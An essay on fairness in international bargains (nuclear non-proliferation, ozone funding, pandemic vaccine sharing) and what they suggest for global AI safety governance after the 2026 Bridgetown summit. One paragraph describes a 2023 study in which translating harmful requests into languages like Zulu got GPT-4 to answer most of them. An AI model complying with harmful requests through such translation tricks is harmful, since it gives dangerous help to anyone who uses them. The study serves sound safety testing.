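Requiring the same percentage cut from every country can preserve the gap between rich and poor countries. If people in a rich country use 1 kg of a chemical each and people in a poor country use 20 grams, a 50% cut leaves them with 500 grams and 10 grams. The rich country can still run most of its refrigerators, while people in the poor country cannot start buying their own.

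The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard for judging global institutions in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They did not require an institution to be fully just, because people disagree so deeply about justice between countries that no institution would qualify. They asked whether it deserves support despite its faults, and gave roughly these conditions:

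- Democratic states continue to consent to it.
- It does not persistently violate basic human rights.
- It brings benefits that no feasible alternative would bring.
- Its conduct matches its own goals and procedures.
- Outsiders can get enough information to check and criticise it, and it can change in response.

Consent alone does not make an agreement legitimate, since a weak state may sign only because staying out would harm it too much. Buchanan and Keohane also give no weight to the consent of governments that don't represent their people. This makes sense as philosophy but is awkward for AI agreements, which need China's signature to work whether or not it adds to their legitimacy.

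### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty openly gives states different rights. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons, while every other member could not have any. In return, Article VI commits members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, and Article IV promises them the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology.

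The five nuclear powers recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have only partly kept their promise to disarm. The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty took effect in 1970, about 70,000 in 1986 and about 12,200 in early 2025. Most of the cuts came from agreements between Washington and Moscow as the Cold War ended, so the treaty probably deserves limited credit. None of the five has given up its weapons, and China more than doubled its arsenal in the years before 2025, to at least 600 warheads. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

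Countries without nuclear weapons have done better at gaining access to peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps about 150 countries use nuclear methods to treat cancer, improve crops and find water. But after India tested a bomb in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the main nuclear exporters agreed to restrict sales of equipment that can make bomb material. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in 2014 that countries receiving the agency's help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek weapons, which gives some support to the restrictions.

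The exporters damaged their case in 2008 by exempting India, which had never joined the treaty. India could then import reactors and fuel while keeping its bombs, so it received much the same reward as members that had given up weapons.

Non-nuclear states had also given up their best means of pressure. When the treaty was due to end or be renewed in 1995, they could have agreed to a short extension and demanded progress on disarmament before granting another. Instead, they made it permanent in return for non-binding promises, including one to work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

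The last three conferences to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) failed to agree on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes four weeks of talks among 130 states in New York. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

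Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees the failures of 2015, 2022 and 2026 as deadlocks over single regional issues, which would mean that the basic bargain is not the problem. This is only partly convincing, because the 2015 conference failed over the Middle East zone, which had been part of the deal to make the treaty permanent. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, also finds members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

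Yet only North Korea has left the treaty. Argentina and Brazil called it discriminatory for decades but joined in the 1990s, after they had begun to inspect each other's nuclear sites. Most members are safer if their neighbours have no bomb, whatever the great powers do. The treaty therefore brings a large benefit, but its most powerful members do not act in line with its stated goals. Its survival for more than 50 years shows that an unfair agreement can last, at least when leaving is dangerous.

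### Paying poorer countries to give up CFCs

The Montreal Protocol also gave states different obligations, but these favoured poorer countries. Those using less than 0.3 kg of CFCs per person each year got ten extra years to comply. China and India still stayed out in 1987. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay to repair it.

In London in 1990, governments agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. They gave it $160 million for the first three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. The White House at first opposed the fund because it feared setting a precedent for climate change, but later gave way. The American share would be about a quarter of the total, or roughly $60 million, far less than the trillions of dollars in health benefits that the Environmental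 Protection Agency expected from the Protocol.

China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the Protocol. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion in spending. Its budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million, the largest so far. One agreement paid Chinese producers $150 million to phase out CFC production.

Seven richer and seven poorer countries sit on the fund's executive committee. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of each group. Neither group can therefore impose conditions or approve funding without the other's support.

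Poorer countries largely met their 2010 deadline for CFCs. The later deadline and the trade restrictions also helped, so nobody can say exactly how much of this the fund achieved. Russia, by comparison, counted as an industrial country and could not draw on the fund. It missed the 1996 deadline and closed its CFC factories only in 2000, after other donors had paid for the closures. But illegal CFC-11 production resumed in eastern China even after the country had accepted payment to stop.

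### Vaccines in return for samples

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO) because companies abroad could use them to develop vaccines that Indonesia feared it could not afford. Governments settled that dispute in 2011 with a framework that asks vaccine manufacturers to share some of their products or technology, but it covers only influenza. During Covid-19, poorer countries again shared information about the virus and waited for vaccines. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

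The Pandemic Agreement of 2025 would set in advance what governments share and what manufacturers provide in return. Under the text that WHO members agreed, governments would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO as it produced them. It would have to donate at least half of that, or 10% of production, and reserve the rest for WHO at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) calls a fixed share of production a key request of developing countries.

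For example, a company that made a billion doses would give WHO at least 100 million and offer it up to 100 million more at a low price. Low- and lower-middle-income countries have nearly half the world's people, so 20% of the doses is much less than their proportional share. But they would get doses from the start, when doses are scarcest, instead of after richer buyers had finished.

None of this is in force. Under a World Health Assembly (2025) resolution, states cannot sign the agreement until they adopt an annex on how the exchange will work. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications (CIDRAP, *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*). Negotiators have been unable to agree on the annex since July 2025. After two weeks of talks in November 2026, the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte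 bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

The main difficulty is timing. A country hands over its sample in the first days of an outbreak and has nothing left to bargain with when vaccines appear months later, so it wants manufacturers to sign contracts before they get access. But if a company can download the genetic sequence from an open database, it can make a vaccine without signing a contract.

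Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, describes an African proposal under which countries or regions would keep control of samples and data. Manufacturers would get access only after accepting an access agreement and signing a benefit contract with WHO. This would protect the exchange of samples and data for benefits, but any delay in access could slow research that everyone needs. Indonesia's spokesperson told the talks that no country wants to depend "on charity" in the next pandemic.

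Several smaller points are also open. In September, members were still discussing which pathogens to cover and which laboratories and databases could take part (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). The term "affordable" also needs a definition. Indonesia proposed basing the price on verified production costs plus a limited margin, but the proposal does not yet specify the limit (South Centre, 2025).

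### The Bridgetown summit

AI has no comparable bargain yet, but governments have begun to discuss what one might contain. On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the United Nations held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to Xinhua's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026). Global Issues' preview, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), listed ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts among those expected. The organisers excluded military uses of AI and did not plan to negotiate a text.

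Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk within a year. He wants it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and support for countries that lack the means to apply it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep governments to the timetable. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation.

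The summit's Call to Action urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, to give each country a basic level of computing power. A pool of 1,000 chips would be far too small to train a frontier model, but countries could use it to test models and run smaller ones in local languages.

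The Multilateral Fund had a budget and a formula for who paid, while an appeal to invest more commits no one to a specific amount. Guterres has separately proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which could become the equivalent if governments fund it.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, made more specific demands. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that she thought a frontier developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a model in an emergency. The US government had shown in June that it could cut Barbadians off from two American models without asking them, and Mottley wants Barbados to have a similar power on its own territory. A kill switch would not work on an open-weight model that someone had already downloaded.

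### Testing a system that someone else built

Mottley argued that a state cannot protect its people if it cannot understand and regulate AI systems. The legal power to ban dangerous models is of little use to a government if nobody in the country can tell which models are dangerous. The government then has to trust the developer, or a foreign regulator that was protecting its own citizens.

Gill said high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. He also said many countries cannot test models built elsewhere. Guterres said 111 of the countries at the UN's dialogue in July had never before joined any discussion on AI.

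A small country does not need to repeat every test. Many governments already rely on American or European regulators to judge new medicines, and a model that can help someone build a weapon is as dangerous in Barbados as in Belgium. But tests done elsewhere miss problems that appear only in local conditions. The UN's scientific panel warned in November that models perform much worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles.

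This weakness can harm people in rich countries too. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 79% of them in at least one of these languages, but under 1% in English. Developers have replaced GPT-4 several times since, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. But anyone with a translation program could have used the same trick, so a testing team in South Africa that found it would have protected people in California too. Rich countries that pay for such teams are therefore acting partly in their own interest, as they were with the Multilateral Fund.

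### Should the capable states go first?

The usual reply is that a few capable states may have to act before every country can help write the rules. Only a handful of countries can inspect frontier developers, and a conference of 190 governments could spend years on a text while the technology changed. In 1998 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that cooperation goes deeper when the most committed states start alone and admit others later, because reluctant members weaken the rules if everyone joins at the start.

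Plans for AI differ in how they would do this. Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing global AI governance* proposes an institution to collect data on who controls computing power. The G7 countries would help found it, but any country could join and share in running it. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) suggests that countries outside the United States and China pool their computers and researchers to build frontier models. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries. This plan would give middle-sized powers more influence, but it would do less for the poorest countries and add competitors to the race.

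Small groups have often grown:

| Group | At the start | Later | Position of newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| World trade agreement | 23 countries in 1947 | More than 160 | Each has to negotiate its terms of entry |
| Antarctic Treaty | 12 countries in 1959 | Nearly 60 | Only those doing substantial research there get a vote, 29 so far |
| Basel Committee | About a dozen countries in 1974 | 28 jurisdictions | China, India and Brazil got seats only in 2009 |
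| Paris agreement on port inspections | 14 countries in 1982 | More than 25 | They must first meet its inspection standards |

The table lists well-known successes, so it probably makes growth in membership look more likely than it is. The G7, by contrast, still has seven members, and governments created the G20 alongside it when they needed a wider group. In most of the cases in the table, newcomers adopted rules that others had written.

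Growth in membership is also poor evidence of fairness. In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber pointed out that a powerful group can leave outsiders worse off. Suppose a country gains 5 from trade, and its neighbours then form a bloc that cuts this to 1. If joining raises its gain to 4, the country will join, although it would have preferred no bloc at all. At Bridgetown, President Macron said by video that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call. This would give companies a strong reason to comply, but most countries had no part in writing those principles.

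Excluded states sometimes create a rival treaty. The Council of Europe opened a convention on cybercrime for signature in 2001, and about 80 countries have joined. India stayed out, partly because it had not helped to write it. Russia campaigned for a UN alternative, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. Human rights groups had warned that governments could use the new treaty to justify surveillance.

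The two European-led appeals on frontier AI have gained support quickly. Leaders from 20 countries backed the appeal by Finland and Norway in September, and 32 states had backed it by 20 November. The Paris Call grew from six governments to 18 heads of state and government. Signing either appeal requires very little of a government, though, so the real test of support will be whether governments join a group that asks new members to pay for something or give something up.

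### Signs of a bargain that could last

The pandemic annex will provide the first evidence. If members adopt it in 2027, the best sign would be early ratification both by countries where new diseases often appear and by countries where companies make vaccines. If only one side joined, the exchange would be of little use. The next pandemic would be a harder test, because a government would have to let vaccine factories in its country send a fifth of their vaccines abroad while its own people were still waiting.

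For AI, it would be encouraging if a test in a poorer country led a developer to repair or withdraw a model everywhere. That would show that the country had real influence over the rules, beyond attending summits. It would also be encouraging if a country able to build a frontier model accepted limits when it could safely have stayed out, since nobody could then say it had joined under pressure.

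Negotiators could also avoid the mistake non-nuclear states made in 1995. They could agree that limits on countries without frontier AI will lapse after, say, five years unless the leading states have paid what they promised and kept to their own limits. If the leading states refused such a clause, other governments would have good reason to doubt their promises.
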